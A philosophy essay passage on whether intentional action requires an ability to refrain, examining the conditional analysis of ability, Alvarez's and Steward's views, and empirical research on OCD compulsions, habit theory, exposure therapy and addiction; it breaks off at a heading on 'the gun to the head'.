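The conditional analysis, an old and simple account of ability, holds that a person is able to do something if and only if she would do it if she chose to. (Some versions say "wanted", "intended" or "tried" instead of "chose".) On this account, the mother could have stayed outside, because she would have stayed on the pavement if she had chosen to. Compatibilists have liked this analysis because such conditionals can be true even if determinism is true.

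Schlosser's *Traditional Compatibilism Reformulated and Defended* describes the standard counterexamples to the conditional analysis of ability. Alan is so terrified of spiders that he couldn't even choose to pick one up. But he is as strong and dexterous as anyone else, so he would pick one up if he chose to. The analysis therefore implies that he is able to, and he clearly isn't. Betty, who is in a coma, would eat her breakfast if she chose to, since she could only choose to if she were awake, but that doesn't mean she is able to eat it now.

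The analysis also wrongly rules out some abilities that people have. J. L. Austin imagined missing a short putt that he could have holed. He chose to hole it and tried to, so it isn't true that he would have holed it if he had chosen to. Storrs-Fox (2025), in *Inability, fallibility, and the positive case for PAP*, takes the example to show that even an ability to do something on a specific occasion is often fallible, meaning that it doesn't guarantee success. So a person who tries to refrain and fails may still have been able to.

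Since Alvarez rejects conditional accounts of two-way powers, she must mean her remark about the warning as evidence of what the mother was able to do, not as a definition of it. It does show that the mother knew how to stay outside and that nothing around her prevented it, but Capes never denied that. Suppose Alan would happily pick up the spider if someone convinced him it was rubber. That would show that his hands work, but not that he can pick up what he takes to be a live spider. The warning similarly changes the mother's view of what she would be doing, since she would no longer think of running in as saving her children.

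Still, we may feel that Alan is unable to do something and the mother merely unwilling. Schlosser proposes a repaired account of ability that would explain this feeling. On this account, a person is able to do something if it is in her repertoire, she would do it if she intended to, and she is able to intend it. She is able to intend it if forming that intention is also in her repertoire and she would form it, for the right reason, in a range of similar situations where she had reason to. She doesn't need control over what her reasons are, because we are supposed to respond to reasons rather than choose them.

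The mother seems to meet these conditions for staying outside, since she would intend to stay out in a range of situations where doing so would help her children. Alan doesn't meet them for picking up spiders, because the required intention isn't in his repertoire. Capes would have to reject the account as a guide to in-the-moment ability, since it implies that the mother was able to do something that, by his stipulation, she had no way of coming to do. I see no neutral test to settle this. The mother was able to refrain if that means being someone who would refrain given a reason to, but not if it means having a way to refrain in her actual situation, with nobody there to give her a reason.

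Alan's case may be a bigger problem for Alvarez than the mother's. When he notices a spider on the wall, he gets up and leaves, perhaps taking his coat and closing the door behind him. He leaves on purpose, to get away from the spider. If he can't bear to stay, he leaves intentionally without having been able to refrain, and here we can't say that he would have stayed if he had been given a good reason. Alvarez would have to say that staying was still up to him, however dreadful he found it.

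### Luther and moral incapacity

Some people seem unable to act differently because of their principles or attachments rather than their fears. Philosophers sometimes call this volitional necessity. The usual example is Martin Luther, who supposedly told the Diet of Worms that he could do no other. Alvarez points out that witnesses didn't record those words. Luther seems to have said that he could not and would not recant, since going against conscience was neither safe nor right.

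Alvarez thinks Luther chose not to recant because he found recanting morally unacceptable. She compares him to a relative who says she can't put you up for the night when she means that it would be very inconvenient. Luther had more at stake, since recanting might have destroyed his integrity, but Alvarez thinks both could have chosen differently.

Bernard Williams used "moral incapacity" for cases in which someone is morally incapable of something, such as lying or betraying a partner. Alvarez doubts that all the usual examples involve a real inability, but she grants that if a woman really can't betray her husband, it isn't up to her whether she does. In that case, Alvarez argues, we needn't regard her not betraying him as an exercise of her agency, just as we don't regard someone's not speaking Dutch as an exercise of agency if she has never learned it.

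This is reasonable as long as the incapacity results only in her *not* doing something. But suppose the mother outside the burning house is morally incapable of standing by while her children burn. Her not standing by then consists in running into the house, which, unlike failing to speak Dutch, is an action. So if a person's character can ever make her unable to do something, it might make her unable to refrain from acting, and her action would then be unavoidable. To rule this out, Alvarez has to rely on her other reply, that people in these situations are always choosing and could always choose differently.

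### Choosing the soap

Steward is more willing to concede that people sometimes can't refrain. In her example, a compulsive handwasher may have to wash, but the washing counts as an action only if some of its details, such as the use of soap, remain up to the handwasher.

Capes sees some appeal in this position because it fits both the idea that action involves choice and the idea that some people can't help doing the general kind of thing they do. But freedom over details doesn't seem to make the washing itself intentional. Someone about to sneeze can often turn her head and may choose which elbow to sneeze into, yet her sneeze isn't intentional. To explain why Ruth's washing is different, we have to mention that she washes to get rid of the contamination. The fact that she could have used less soap adds little to that explanation.

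Steward can agree, because she treats freedom over details as necessary for action, not as the whole explanation of what makes an action intentional. She could say that the washing is an action because some of its details are up to Ruth, and that it is intentional under the description "washing my hands" because that is what Ruth has a reason to do. This view is coherent, but holding it means giving up the refraining requirement.

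Capes goes further and questions whether acting requires any freedom over details. He imagines a handwasher whose painstaking routine fixes the order and speed of the steps. If a compulsion can make washing unavoidable, it might make these details unavoidable too. She washes in exactly this way because she wants and intends to, so Capes thinks denying that she is acting would be controversial at best.

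Steward finds it very hard to imagine someone under such tight constraints. She has a point, because no routine covers everything. It may require forty seconds on each palm and leave the angle of the wrist open. But if the angle varies by a degree from day to day, and the handwasher neither notices nor cares, this variation seems no more up to her than the moment of decay is up to a radium atom. Only details that the handwasher can control could help Steward's case, and a strict enough routine would settle those.

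It would also be strange if the strictness of the routine decided whether she was acting. A woman who has to follow twelve steps in order is carrying out a more demanding plan than one who just has to get her hands clean, and she probably pays closer attention to what she is doing. Yet Steward's view could imply that the first woman isn't acting and the second is.

### Braking without thinking

Capes suspects that Steward's difficulty comes from thinking about long activities with many steps, so he offers a quicker example. A child darts into the road, and a driver slams on his brakes without thinking. The driver has no time to acquire a motive for not braking, and he has very few details to choose between. Capes still thinks he brakes intentionally and for a good reason, to avoid hitting the child.

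Braking is hard to place on Alvarez's continuum, which runs from the reflexes of systems within a person to actions of her own. The driver had to learn it, and it serves his purposes, unlike a twitch. But a nervous passenger will sometimes stamp on the floor where the brake would be, though she knows there is no pedal. Her foot seems to respond to the sight of danger whether or not moving it would help. If the driver's foot moves in the same way, his reason may better explain why he acquired the habit than why he braked just then.

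Vander Laan discusses the similar example of a driver who presses the accelerator when the light turns green. He thinks the driver has some desire to press it, but that if we doubt this, we should also doubt whether pressing it is an action rather than a reflex. The same could be said of braking. Making the braking more automatic makes it more convincing that the driver couldn't refrain, but less convincing that he acted.

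Fast actions raise a separate question about when a person must be able to refrain. Storrs-Fox, writing about moral responsibility, imagines that Laura punches Al. Ten milliseconds before her fist lands, it is too late to stop, because a decision would take perhaps 200 milliseconds to affect her movements. If the refraining requirement demanded an ability to refrain at the moment of contact, every punch would be a counterexample. Its defenders should therefore count an ability that the agent had slightly earlier. Laura could have held back 300 milliseconds before her fist landed, so her punch is not a counterexample. The driver's case might be one if he couldn't have held back at any time after he saw the child, but then he may also have had no time to act for a reason.

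The mother is a better example than the driver because she has time to know what she is doing. She can see the house as she runs, and she could tell a neighbour, without stopping, why she was going in.

### Requiring only a general ability

Capes offers Alvarez and Pickard a compromise, on which an agent needs only a general ability to refrain. The mother had a general ability to stay out of burning houses, Ruth has a general ability to leave her hands alone, and even the frightened bank teller had a general ability to keep money in a drawer.

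Alvarez also requires an opportunity to refrain, and Capes grants that the mother had one if opportunities depend only on external circumstances. The table compares the three requirements, which exclude different things, and assumes that Capes is right about the mother.

| | General ability to refrain | General ability and external opportunity | In-the-moment ability to refrain |
|---|---|---|---|
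| Someone whose knee jerks under a doctor's hammer | no | no | no |
| Jim, whose limbs the earthquake shakes | yes | no | no |
| A sleepwalker | yes | yes | no |
| The mother at the burning house | yes | yes | no |
| Ruth's colleague, who rinses his hands once | yes | yes | yes |

If the power to refrain is only a general ability, Jim has it, since he normally has no trouble keeping still. Requiring an external opportunity as well excludes Jim but not the sleepwalker, who could stay in bed if he were awake and is not forced out of it by anything external. Requiring an ability to refrain in the moment excludes the sleepwalker, but it also excludes the mother. None of these requirements distinguishes the mother from the sleepwalker, although she is plainly acting intentionally and he, if Alvarez is right, is mostly not acting at all. The obvious difference is that the mother is aware of what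 she is doing and why.

A necessary condition doesn't have to draw every distinction by itself, but it should exclude something we don't already exclude on other grounds. It is hard to find anything that only the general ability condition excludes. The knee jerk fails to meet the condition, but we already knew it wasn't intentional, because nobody jerks her knee for a reason when the hammer hits it.

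Suppose a woman has washed her hands every time she touched a door handle since early childhood and has never once been able to refrain, but is otherwise just like Ruth. If she lacks even a general ability to refrain, the weak requirement implies that she has never washed her hands intentionally after touching a door handle. That seems wrong, since she washes out of the same fear as Ruth and with as much care. Perhaps she does have the general ability, because leaving one's hands unwashed takes hardly any knowledge or skill, but then the requirement doesn't rule out that her washing is intentional.

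## Whether compulsions in OCD are intentional actions

Ruth is a counterexample to the refraining requirement only if she washes her hands intentionally. But she is a fictional character whose purpose in washing is stipulated, so a defender of the requirement can fairly ask whether real compulsions have a purpose too. If they turn out to be closer to tics or reflexes, they aren't intentional actions, and being unable to stop them doesn't count against the requirement.

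### What people with OCD do and report

Denys (2011), in *Obsessionality & compulsivity*, describes a young mother who keeps having the thought of strangling her baby daughter. She doesn't want to harm the child, and the thought terrifies her. Whenever it comes, she washes her hands. This seems to her to rinse the thought away, and it makes her less anxious. She has to wash exactly eight times, without touching anything else or thinking about her daughter, and if she gets it wrong she starts again. She now does this twelve times a day for about twenty-five minutes, and finds it more annoying than the thought.

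A patient with a washing compulsion has the obsessive thought against her will, but she washes with great care, because a ritual works only if she gives it her full attention. Denys observes that patients resent an obsession for taking their attention away from the world, but during a ritual they resent being distracted from it.

Denys thinks that even patients who know a ritual is excessive can lose sight of this while they are absorbed in it. The absorption can also defeat the ritual's purpose. Someone afraid of burglars may check the lock on the front door for hours and never notice that the attic window is ajar.

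In Denys's account, washing seems to begin as a free and deliberate way of calming down, and the feeling of being driven may come later. As washing loses its effect, the person needs more of it, much as an addict needs more of a drug, until she washes mainly to avoid the distress of not washing. If that is right, a plainly intentional act can gradually become compulsive, and there is no obvious moment at which it would have stopped being intentional.

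Stern, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *The buildup of an urge in obsessive–compulsive disorder*, report that many patients repeat an act because of an uncomfortable sensation or urge, without fearing anything in particular. They compare these urges to the everyday urge to blink, swallow or scratch. A person who keeps straightening a row of books might say only that the row felt wrong before. That is a weaker reason than the young mother's, but people who scratch an itch have no better reason, and they usually scratch on purpose.

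### Tics and anarchic hands

A tic is a sudden, repeated movement or sound, such as a jerk of the head or a clearing of the throat. Tics often follow an urge, and many people can hold them back for a while, though the discomfort grows as they do. Compulsions share both features, so we can't tell from either one whether a movement is intentional.

A person's own aims shape her compulsions more than her tics. The young mother counts her washes, keeps her mind off her daughter and judges whether she has washed properly. She can get the washing wrong by her own rules, but a tic usually can't be done wrong. When somebody repeats a small movement until it feels right, it may be hard to say whether it is a tic or a compulsion.

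In anarchic hand syndrome, a person's hand may reach for things or undo buttons against her will, and she doesn't experience the movements as her own. Giuliani, Martoni and colleagues (2017) mention the syndrome in *Who Has Done It?*, along with schizophrenia, among the conditions that researchers have linked to an impaired sense of agency, the feeling of causing and controlling what one does. The young mother, by contrast, says that she has to wash her hands, not that they wash themselves.

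### Purpose, monitoring and the question "why?"

The young mother's purpose is to calm herself, and she believes that washing will do so. She also monitors and corrects what she is doing. Vazard (2021), in *From Habits to Compulsions*, quotes a textbook on movement disorders that calls compulsions "voluntary, goal-directed, non-rhythmic and under conscious control". Vazard also cites the philosopher Judit Szalai, who thinks that patients start compulsive acts themselves and for a reason, to control intrusive thoughts.

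When clinicians call a compulsion "voluntary", they may mean only that it isn't a tic or a spasm, so the word alone is weak evidence that the compulsion is intentional. The patient's answer to "why are you doing that?" is better evidence. Anscombe used this question to pick out intentional actions. If a person rejects the question, for example by saying that she didn't know she was doing it, her action isn't intentional under that description.

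People with OCD often answer "I have to" when asked why they are doing something, but the answer is ambiguous. Someone in a sneezing fit might say it to reject the question, since she has no reason for sneezing. A man running for the last train might also say it, though he has a good reason to run. We can usually tell which is meant by asking what would happen if the person didn't do it. The man would miss his train and the young mother would become very anxious, but the sneezer has no such answer to give.

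### Reasons that the agent doesn't believe

Some patients give a reason for their compulsion that they don't seem to believe. Gillan and Robbins (2014), in *Goal-directed learning and obsessive–compulsive disorder*, mention a patient who feels compelled to flick a light switch to avert a traffic accident, though she knows the switch has no connection with any accident. They argue that this awareness is a serious problem for the view that compulsions are attempts to prevent harm.

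A woman who doesn't believe that the switch prevents accidents can't flick it for that reason, which also looks like a problem for the view that compulsions are intentional. But she may have another reason. She wants to be rid of her dread and believes, often correctly, that flicking the switch will ease it for a while. That is enough for her to flick it intentionally, even if she isn't intentionally preventing an accident. She doesn't need to understand why the method works, any more than someone who takes an aspirin does.

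She may also be less certain than she claims. People touch wood after denying that they are superstitious, and they do it on purpose. When the feared event is a child's death, even a tiny doubt can make a two-second precaution seem worthwhile. Smith (2022), in *The Moral Psychology of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, considers several accounts of the attitude behind such rituals, including wavering beliefs and automatic responses that conflict with belief, and proposes that it is a construal, roughly a way of seeing a situation. Which account is correct matters less here than it would to a theory of belief, because the woman's wish for relief gives her a reason on any of them.

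### Feeling out of control

A patient who says she is out of control might mean that she isn't the one acting, that she can't stop, or that she can't tell whether the act has worked. Only the first would directly count against the act being intentional.

Denys distinguishes feeling compelled from being compelled, where one mental event makes another inevitable whether or not the person notices. On this account, people acting compulsively feel an absolute loss of control while exercising a lot of it, whereas people acting impulsively feel in control but aren't. The claim about impulsive people is probably too sweeping, but the control people feel they have can clearly differ from the control they do have. A nervous speaker, for example, may feel she is losing control of a talk while she delivers every sentence as planned.

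Psychologists have studied the sense of agency more directly, though mostly by looking at whether people link their actions to the effects. *A Psychophysical Window onto the Subjective Experience of Compulsion* (Schmidt, Wagner and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment by Gentsch and colleagues in which participants saw some images that they had triggered by pressing a key and others that simply appeared. The brain normally responds less strongly to images the person has triggered. This reduction was smaller in patients with OCD, which may mean that their brains predict the results of their actions less well. When asked, however, the patients tended, if anything, to claim more agency than healthy people did. Schmidt and colleagues warn that such answers may reflect an exaggerated sense of responsibility, which is common in OCD, rather than what acting feels like at the time.

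Giuliani and colleagues tested 21 patients with checking compulsions and 21 healthy people. The participants watched balls moving on a screen and had to work out what was causing the beeps they heard, which was sometimes their own eye movements. In a later task, they had to judge whether their eye movements were producing the beeps or whether they were hearing a replay from an earlier trial. The patients did worse on many of the measures. But the researchers suggest that the patients' less flexible thinking may be part of the explanation, and eye movements don't normally cause beeps. A person could be slow to discover that her eye movements were causing beeps and still know that she was washing her hands.

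Schmidt and Wagner (2025), in *Implicit and explicit sense of agency in individuals with obsessive-compulsive tendencies*, used a method that relies on judgements of time rather than reports of control. When people press a key and hear a tone a moment later, they tend to judge the two as closer together in time than they were. Many researchers treat this as an indirect sign of a sense of agency, though they disagree about what it measures. Participants watched a rotating clock hand, pressed a key whenever they liked and heard a tone 250 milliseconds later. They then reported where the hand had been at the press or at the tone. Schmidt and Wagner compared these reports with judgements made when the press or tone occurred alone.

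They tested 29 healthy volunteers, none of whom had OCD, and divided them at the median of a questionnaire about obsessive-compulsive symptoms. The 15 people in the higher group averaged only 9.7 on a scale that runs to 72, and the 14 in the lower group averaged 2.3. Judgements of when the tone occurred shifted towards the press by an average of 35 milliseconds in the higher group and 71 in the lower group, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Judgements of the press shifted towards the tone by an average of 30 milliseconds in the higher group and 20 in the lower group, again without a significant difference. With so few people, the study had only about a one in four chance of detecting a difference in the tone judgements as large as the one observed, so this isn't good evidence that the groups were alike. An earlier experiment by Oren and colleagues, with 54 people high in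 obsessive-compulsive tendencies and 48 low in them, did find a significantly smaller shift in the tone judgements of the high group.

The volunteers in the 2025 study also filled in a questionnaire about their general sense of agency. The group with stronger obsessive-compulsive tendencies scored 78.07 out of 91 and the group with weaker tendencies scored 84.00, a statistically significant difference. By contrast, when Oren and colleagues had asked about control over the task itself, people with stronger tendencies reported more of it.

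*The Sense of Agency Scale* (Tapal, Oren and colleagues, 2017) introduced the questionnaire, which asks people how far they agree with statements such as "I am in full control of what I do" and "My actions just happen without my intention". In a sample of 408 adults, Tapal and colleagues found a correlation of 0.35 between obsessive-compulsive symptoms and agreement with the statements about lacking agency. So people with more symptoms seem to feel somewhat less in control of their lives. But a score of 78 averages about six on a seven-point scale for each statement, which is hardly the score of people who feel they don't control their actions. Nothing in these studies indicates that people with OCD experience their rituals as somebody else's doing.

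### The theory that compulsions are habits

People can be mistaken about why they act, and according to one influential theory, people with OCD often are. Psychologists distinguish goal-directed behaviour, which depends on what a person expects to get and whether she wants it, from habits, which a stimulus triggers whether or not she still wants the result. A man who goes to the kitchen for his keys, but washes his hands because he always does so on entering, is acting from habit. *A trans-diagnostic perspective on obsessive-compulsive disorder* bluntly states the theory's claim that compulsions "are not a search for safety".

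The usual test for a habit is to make the result of an action worthless and see whether the person keeps doing it. The psychologist Claire Gillan and her colleagues used this test in *Disruption in the balance between goal-directed behavior and habit learning* (2011), with 21 patients with OCD and 30 healthy people. Participants learned which responses to different stimuli would win them items worth points. Some of the items then lost their value, so participants should have stopped responding for them. The patients responded for worthless items more often than the healthy group, especially those with more severe symptoms.

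However, the patients also knew less about which response produced which item, so some of them may have responded because they were wrong about what they would win. Someone who forgets that a friend has moved and posts a letter to the old address still posts it intentionally.

A later experiment largely avoids this difficulty. In *Enhanced avoidance habits in obsessive-compulsive disorder* (2014), 25 patients and 25 healthy people learned to avoid electric shocks to their wrists by responding to warning signals. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist. After a little training, both groups could hold back the response that was no longer needed. After 30 more trials with each signal, the patients made more unnecessary responses than the healthy group, although both groups understood the task equally well and had similar expectations of being shocked.

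In *Functional Neuroimaging of Avoidance Habits in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, Gillan and colleagues repeated the shock task with 37 patients and 33 healthy people in a brain scanner. The patients again responded more often than the healthy people to the signal for the disconnected shock. Patients who reported a stronger urge to respond did so more, with a correlation of 0.67. But 22 of the 37 patients never responded to that signal, so most showed no sign of the habit despite identical training.

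The 2014 experiment produced the most troubling finding for anyone who relies on patients' reasons. When the experimenters asked patients why they had kept responding, many said it was habit, but some said they thought they could still get a shock, even though patients had rated this as very unlikely moments earlier. Gillan and Robbins suggest that patients were making sense of an urge they couldn't otherwise explain, and that obsessions may arise in the same way. For example, a woman may feel compelled to clean and conclude that she must be afraid of contamination. Her fear would then result from the compulsion, though Gillan and Robbins allow that it could then strengthen the compulsion.

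If that were generally true, the young mother's explanation would be poor evidence of why she washes. But the finding concerns some of the patients in one small, exploratory part of a study, and they were explaining a response they had learned that day. It is weak evidence that she is wrong about the thought that comes before each wash.

### How well the evidence supports the theory

Some later work suggests the same. *Opening new vistas on obsessive-compulsive disorder with the observing response task* describes an experiment by Vaghi and colleagues in which an action began to have less effect on the outcome. The patients reported noticing this but didn't adjust their behaviour properly. Their actions didn't match what they knew, as one would expect of a habit.

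Other results suggest that the problem is weak pursuit of goals rather than unusually strong habits. In the scanner, the patients who kept responding had an overactive caudate nucleus, a region deep in the brain. The commentary *Failure Modes of the Will* points out that researchers associate the caudate more with pursuing goals than with habits, so the activity may reflect failed efforts to overcome a habit. Voon, Baek and colleagues (2015), in *Motivation and value influences in the relative balance of goal-directed and habitual behaviour*, found that patients relied on habit more than healthy volunteers when playing for rewards, but not when trying to avoid losses. This fits poorly with the theory, since most compulsions are attempts to avoid something.

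The method also has critics. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failed attempts to produce habits experimentally, including one that used the shock task. If extra practice doesn't reliably turn an action into a habit, it is less clear why some patients kept responding.

Banca, Herrojo Ruiz and colleagues (2024), in *Action sequence learning, habits, and automaticity in obsessive-compulsive disorder*, tried to study habits without relying on worthless outcomes. For a month, 32 patients and 33 healthy people practised two sequences of finger movements every day on a phone app. The researchers had expected the patients' movements to become automatic sooner, but they became automatic to a similar degree in both groups. The patients described themselves as more habit-bound in everyday life, and they practised more than the healthy group. When they later had to choose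 between sequences that differed in physical effort, they tended to prefer the ones they had practised, especially if their compulsions were severe. The researchers suggest that familiar actions may have become valuable to them in their own right. If so, the patients had a good reason to perform these actions, because they had come to like them or find them soothing, and weren't just responding to a trigger.

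*Neural mechanisms underlying cognitive inflexibility in obsessive-compulsive disorder*, a 2026 review, suggests that weak goal-directed control may give habits more influence. This more cautious version of the theory is compatible with compulsions having a purpose.

### Vazard's objection

Vazard argues that the theory gets the experience of OCD backwards. Habits free us from having to attend to what we do, but people with OCD attend to routine actions far too much. They don't trust themselves to lock a door or wash their hands automatically, so they do it deliberately, step by step. This attention may only increase their doubts, and then they repeat the action. Someone who locks a door out of habit may be unable to remember whether they locked it, but someone with OCD may be unsure even after watching the key turn.

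This is a strong objection to treating the young mother's washing as automatic. She has to concentrate for the ritual to count, and a habit would not normally need her undivided attention. The objection is weaker against the idea that a habit starts the ritual, because a dirty door handle might trigger an urge in Ruth that has nothing to do with her goals, and she might then wash with great care.

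Gillan and Robbins deny that habits are just absent-minded slips, and stress the urge that comes with them. But if habit supplies only the urge, and Ruth washes to make the urge go away, she is washing for a reason. Similarly, people drink intentionally even though they don't choose to be thirsty. For the habit theory to threaten the claim that Ruth acts intentionally, the stimulus must produce the washing itself, whatever she wants or believes.

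### If some compulsions are purely habitual

Some compulsions may not be fully intentional. Vazard accepts Szalai's point that a patient's acts can become partly automatic, though Szalai would no longer call such acts compulsions, but habitual movements that have lost their meaning. Vazard also concedes that in some people with severe, long-standing OCD, the behaviour seems cut off from their intentions and reasons.

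Even then, habitual behaviour can still be intentional. Vazard points out that a practised typist presses the keys without deliberating but still means to press them. Frankfurt thought that idle movements, such as drumming one's fingers or scratching one's head while reading, were neither actions nor things that merely happen to a person. In *Action, Reason and Will*, Ally (2025) replies that skilled drivers and violinists also pay little conscious attention to their movements, yet nobody doubts that they are acting.

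The comparison helps, but it doesn't settle whether compulsions are intentional. A violinist doesn't attend to each finger, but she plays the sonata because she wants to, and she would stop if the concert hall caught fire. If someone's hands made washing motions whenever she saw a sink, whether or not she was anxious, thought her hands were dirty or expected relief, it would be hard to find a description under which she was washing intentionally. Her washing would then be no counterexample to the refraining requirement, even if she couldn't stop it.

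This wouldn't protect the requirement against compulsions that are intentional, but it does create a difficulty for the requirement's critics. The rituals of people with the most severe and long-standing OCD may have the least to do with their reasons, yet that is where a critic would naturally look for people who can't stop. The critic has to show instead that someone like the young mother, who counts to eight, notices a mistake and starts again, couldn't have left the tap alone.

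## Whether people with OCD are able to refrain

Alvarez and Pickard think that people with OCD can refrain, though they accept that it may be extremely hard. If they are right about every compulsive act, OCD provides no counterexample to the refraining requirement. But a single intentional act of washing that one patient couldn't avoid would be a counterexample, even if most patients could usually refrain.

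### The case that patients keep the ability

Pickard writes about "disorders of agency", a term that *From the Consulting Room to the Court Room* applies to psychiatric disorders, such as addictions and personality disorders, whose core symptoms include things that people do or fail to do. OCD seems to fit, since compulsions are things that people do. Pickard argues that the standard treatment for these disorders undermines the idea that patients' desires are irresistible. She thinks choice plays a powerful part in that treatment, which would be hard to explain if patients had no choice.

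On her view, a disorder can impair someone's control without eliminating it. That is plausible as a description of people over time, but a patient whose control is usually only impaired might have none on a particular occasion, just as a man with a bad knee may manage most staircases and still be unable to climb a particular one.

Alvarez argues in *Agency and Two-way Powers* that, as with resistance to pain, we can't tell whether a patient who gives in was unable to resist or merely found it very hard. She therefore takes talk of irresistible desires to express the "perhaps immense difficulty" of refraining, and sometimes the lack of an effective motive to refrain.

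This is a fair warning, but it doesn't establish either that people with OCD can refrain or that they can't. Because compulsions recur, OCD also provides a kind of evidence that the case of the frightened bank teller doesn't. The young mother washes twelve times a day, or more than four thousand times a year. If she sometimes held out against an equally strong urge in similar circumstances, that would be some evidence that she could have held out on other days. If she never held out in four thousand attempts, it would start to look as if she couldn't.

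Alvarez also points out how much control patients have. They attend to detail, avoid risks, plan carefully and break off when circumstances require it. Their planning shows little about whether they can stop, just as Anna's skilful steering doesn't show that she can let go of the wheel. Breaking off is better evidence that they can stop. If Ruth turns off the tap because her manager walks in, she has interrupted a ritual she felt driven to finish.

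But Alvarez claims only that patients will refrain if they see reason to "within their pathology". If Ruth stops because she notices that the sink is filthy, she is acting on her fear of contamination, not resisting it. The manager's arrival is a better test, but it gives her a new motive. Capes would say that she may have no way of acquiring such a motive on an ordinary afternoon.

### Exposure and response prevention

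As a final argument, Alvarez asks how therapy could begin if patients really lacked the ability to refrain, since therapists often treat compulsions by gradually getting patients used to refraining.

She has in mind treatments such as exposure and response prevention. According to *Virtual Exposure With Response Prevention for Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, patients face something that provokes their obsession and learn to resist the urge to perform the ritual. This is meant to show them that the trigger is less threatening than it seems, and that their distress falls by itself or becomes manageable. They may face the trigger in real life or only imagine it, though imagined exposure has lower long-term success rates.

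Henden, Melberg and Røgeberg (2013), in *Addiction*, describe how this works for someone who washes because she fears contamination by dogs. The therapist asks her to pat a dog and then wait for a set time before washing her hands or bathing. The wait gets longer over the course of the sessions. If she keeps to the plan with each of her triggers, her discomfort and her desire to wash gradually diminish.

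The treatment helps many people. *Willingness to experience unpleasant thoughts, emotions, and bodily sensations at admission*, a study of inpatients with OCD, cites an effect size of 1.33 for cognitive behavioural therapy that includes exposure and response prevention. This means a difference in symptoms of 1.33 standard deviations, and psychologists conventionally call anything above 0.8 large. But Morein-Zamir and Anholt (2021) report in *Stopping a Response When You Really Care about the Action* that about half of patients don't respond adequately to the first-line treatments, which include medication as well as exposure.

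*CBT for OCD* (Morris and Nightingale, 2014) reports that 25% of patients refuse exposure and response prevention. Most who start therapy seem to finish it, at least among the young people covered by *CBT and pharmacotherapy after nonresponse for anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorders in youth*, a meta-analysis of second treatments for patients whose first had failed. Across 19 groups of patients with OCD, an average of 9% dropped out, ranging from none to 32%. The average was 6% for CBT and 19% for medication, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. In the seven groups with suitable data, everyday functioning improved by an average of 1.65 standard deviations. This compares patients before and after treatment, so some might have improved anyway.

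None of these figures measures how often patients managed to refrain. A woman might leave her hands unwashed for hours every day and still have such distressing thoughts that her treatment counts as a failure. Someone who refuses treatment may just be unwilling to go through with it, so her refusal isn't a failed attempt to refrain. But refusals limit what we can infer from the people who take part, because those who find refraining hardest are probably more likely to refuse.

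Alvarez's question about how therapy could begin is fairly easy to answer. A patient might start with a trigger that barely frightens her and be able to cope with the dog only months later, because the treatment has given her an ability she used to lack. Similarly, a man who can't lift a hundred kilos can start training with forty, and this doesn't show that he could have lifted a hundred all along.

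The patient who pats the dog and waits is harder to explain away. She has just touched the thing she fears, and she wants to wash. If she puts off washing from three o'clock until five past, she has refrained at three, so her urge at that moment didn't make washing unavoidable, even if she gives in five minutes later. Since the treatment is designed to provoke such urges, it provides some of the best evidence that people with OCD can refrain in the moment, and not just in general.

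### Refraining with help and refraining alone

That evidence comes mainly from people who have a therapist beside them, and how much we can infer from it about Ruth depends on what the therapist contributes. Perhaps his calm manner half persuades the patient that the dog is harmless. Her urge is then weaker than it would be at home, and she hasn't shown that she could resist the stronger one. Or perhaps he teaches her to turn her attention elsewhere until the dread subsides. She has then learned a skill, and we can't assume that she could have refrained without it.

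But he may only give her an extra reason to hold out, such as not wanting to disappoint him. That would fit Alvarez's view that people can have an ability without a motive to use it. Henden and colleagues interpret the treatment in roughly this way. They think the best explanation of its success is that patients already have the capacity for self-control, and therapy gives them an incentive to try harder to use it.

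Therapy probably works in all of these ways, and we can't tell from its overall success rate how much each contributes. We can learn more from what patients do between sessions. A patient who touches her front door with nobody watching and goes to bed without washing has refrained on her own. If she can do this in the first week, before she has had time to learn much, she could probably have done it earlier, but if it takes her three months, we know only that she can do it now.

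Treatment also suggests that some patients who say they can't stop are mistaken about what would happen if they did. They may expect the dread to keep growing until they wash or go mad, when in fact it would level off and fade. This gives us a reason to question their claim that they can't stop. But a false belief can still prevent someone from acting. A man convinced that a sturdy ladder will collapse under him may be unable to bring himself to climb it.

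### What addiction adds

Much of the research on stopping that philosophers cite is about drugs. In *Craving for drugs*, Pickard (2024) tries to refute an image of craving that goes back at least to 1812, when the physician Benjamin Rush quoted a drinker who said that if a cannon were constantly firing between him and a keg of rum, he couldn't refrain from passing in front of it.

Early experiments on rats seemed to support this image. Rats with unlimited access to cocaine kept pressing a lever for it, neglecting food and water, and 90% of them died within three weeks. But they lived alone in bare cages with nothing else to do. When Serge Ahmed gave rats a second lever that delivered sweet water, 90% of them chose the water over the drug, even after long drug use. In later experiments by Marco Venniro and colleagues, nearly all the rats preferred the company of other rats to drugs.

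Addicts also respond to alternatives. In contingency management, patients receive vouchers, prizes or paid work if they stay off drugs, and Pickard calls it highly effective. Henden and colleagues cite population studies in which most addicts quit by their mid-thirties, often without help. In *Alternative Models of Addiction*, Pickard, Ahmed and Foddy (2015) report Gene Heyman's argument that the data on recovery fit a model in which addicts choose to use drugs. Alvarez adds that long-term addicts sometimes quit from one day to the next.

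This is good evidence that addicts have a general ability to refrain. It is weaker evidence that they can refrain on a particular occasion, since someone who quits on Tuesday may have been able to do so only because something had changed since Monday. Generalising from addiction to OCD is also risky. An addict may prefer a voucher to the pleasure of a drug, but a mother who thinks that her ritual keeps her child alive is unlikely to prefer any reward to performing it. Getting hold of drugs also often takes hours, with many opportunities to turn back, whereas someone with OCD may be able to start washing their hands within seconds of feeling the urge.

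Pickard also gives an argument that would apply to any desire. Imagine an alcoholic about to take the first drink of the day, with a powerful craving for the vodka in front of him. The bartender convinces him that the glass contains poison instead. Pickard predicts that he won't drink it unless he wants to die, however strong his craving. If there were only a one in ten chance that it was poison, or if it were vodka with enough poison mixed in to make him sick, only some people would drink it. With a high enough risk or dose, nobody would. Pickard concludes that the idea of an irresistible desire is suspect, because behaviour we can explain by desire also depends on belief, and so wouldn't persist in all circumstances.

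The conclusion follows if a desire is irresistible only when the person would act on it *no matter what*. But the refraining requirement concerns only whether a person can resist on a given occasion. The drinker might be unable to resist ordinary vodka even if he would leave a glass of poison alone. Ruth presumably wouldn't wash her hands if she believed that sewage was coming out of the tap, but she might still be unable to stop when the water is clean.

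### The gun to the head

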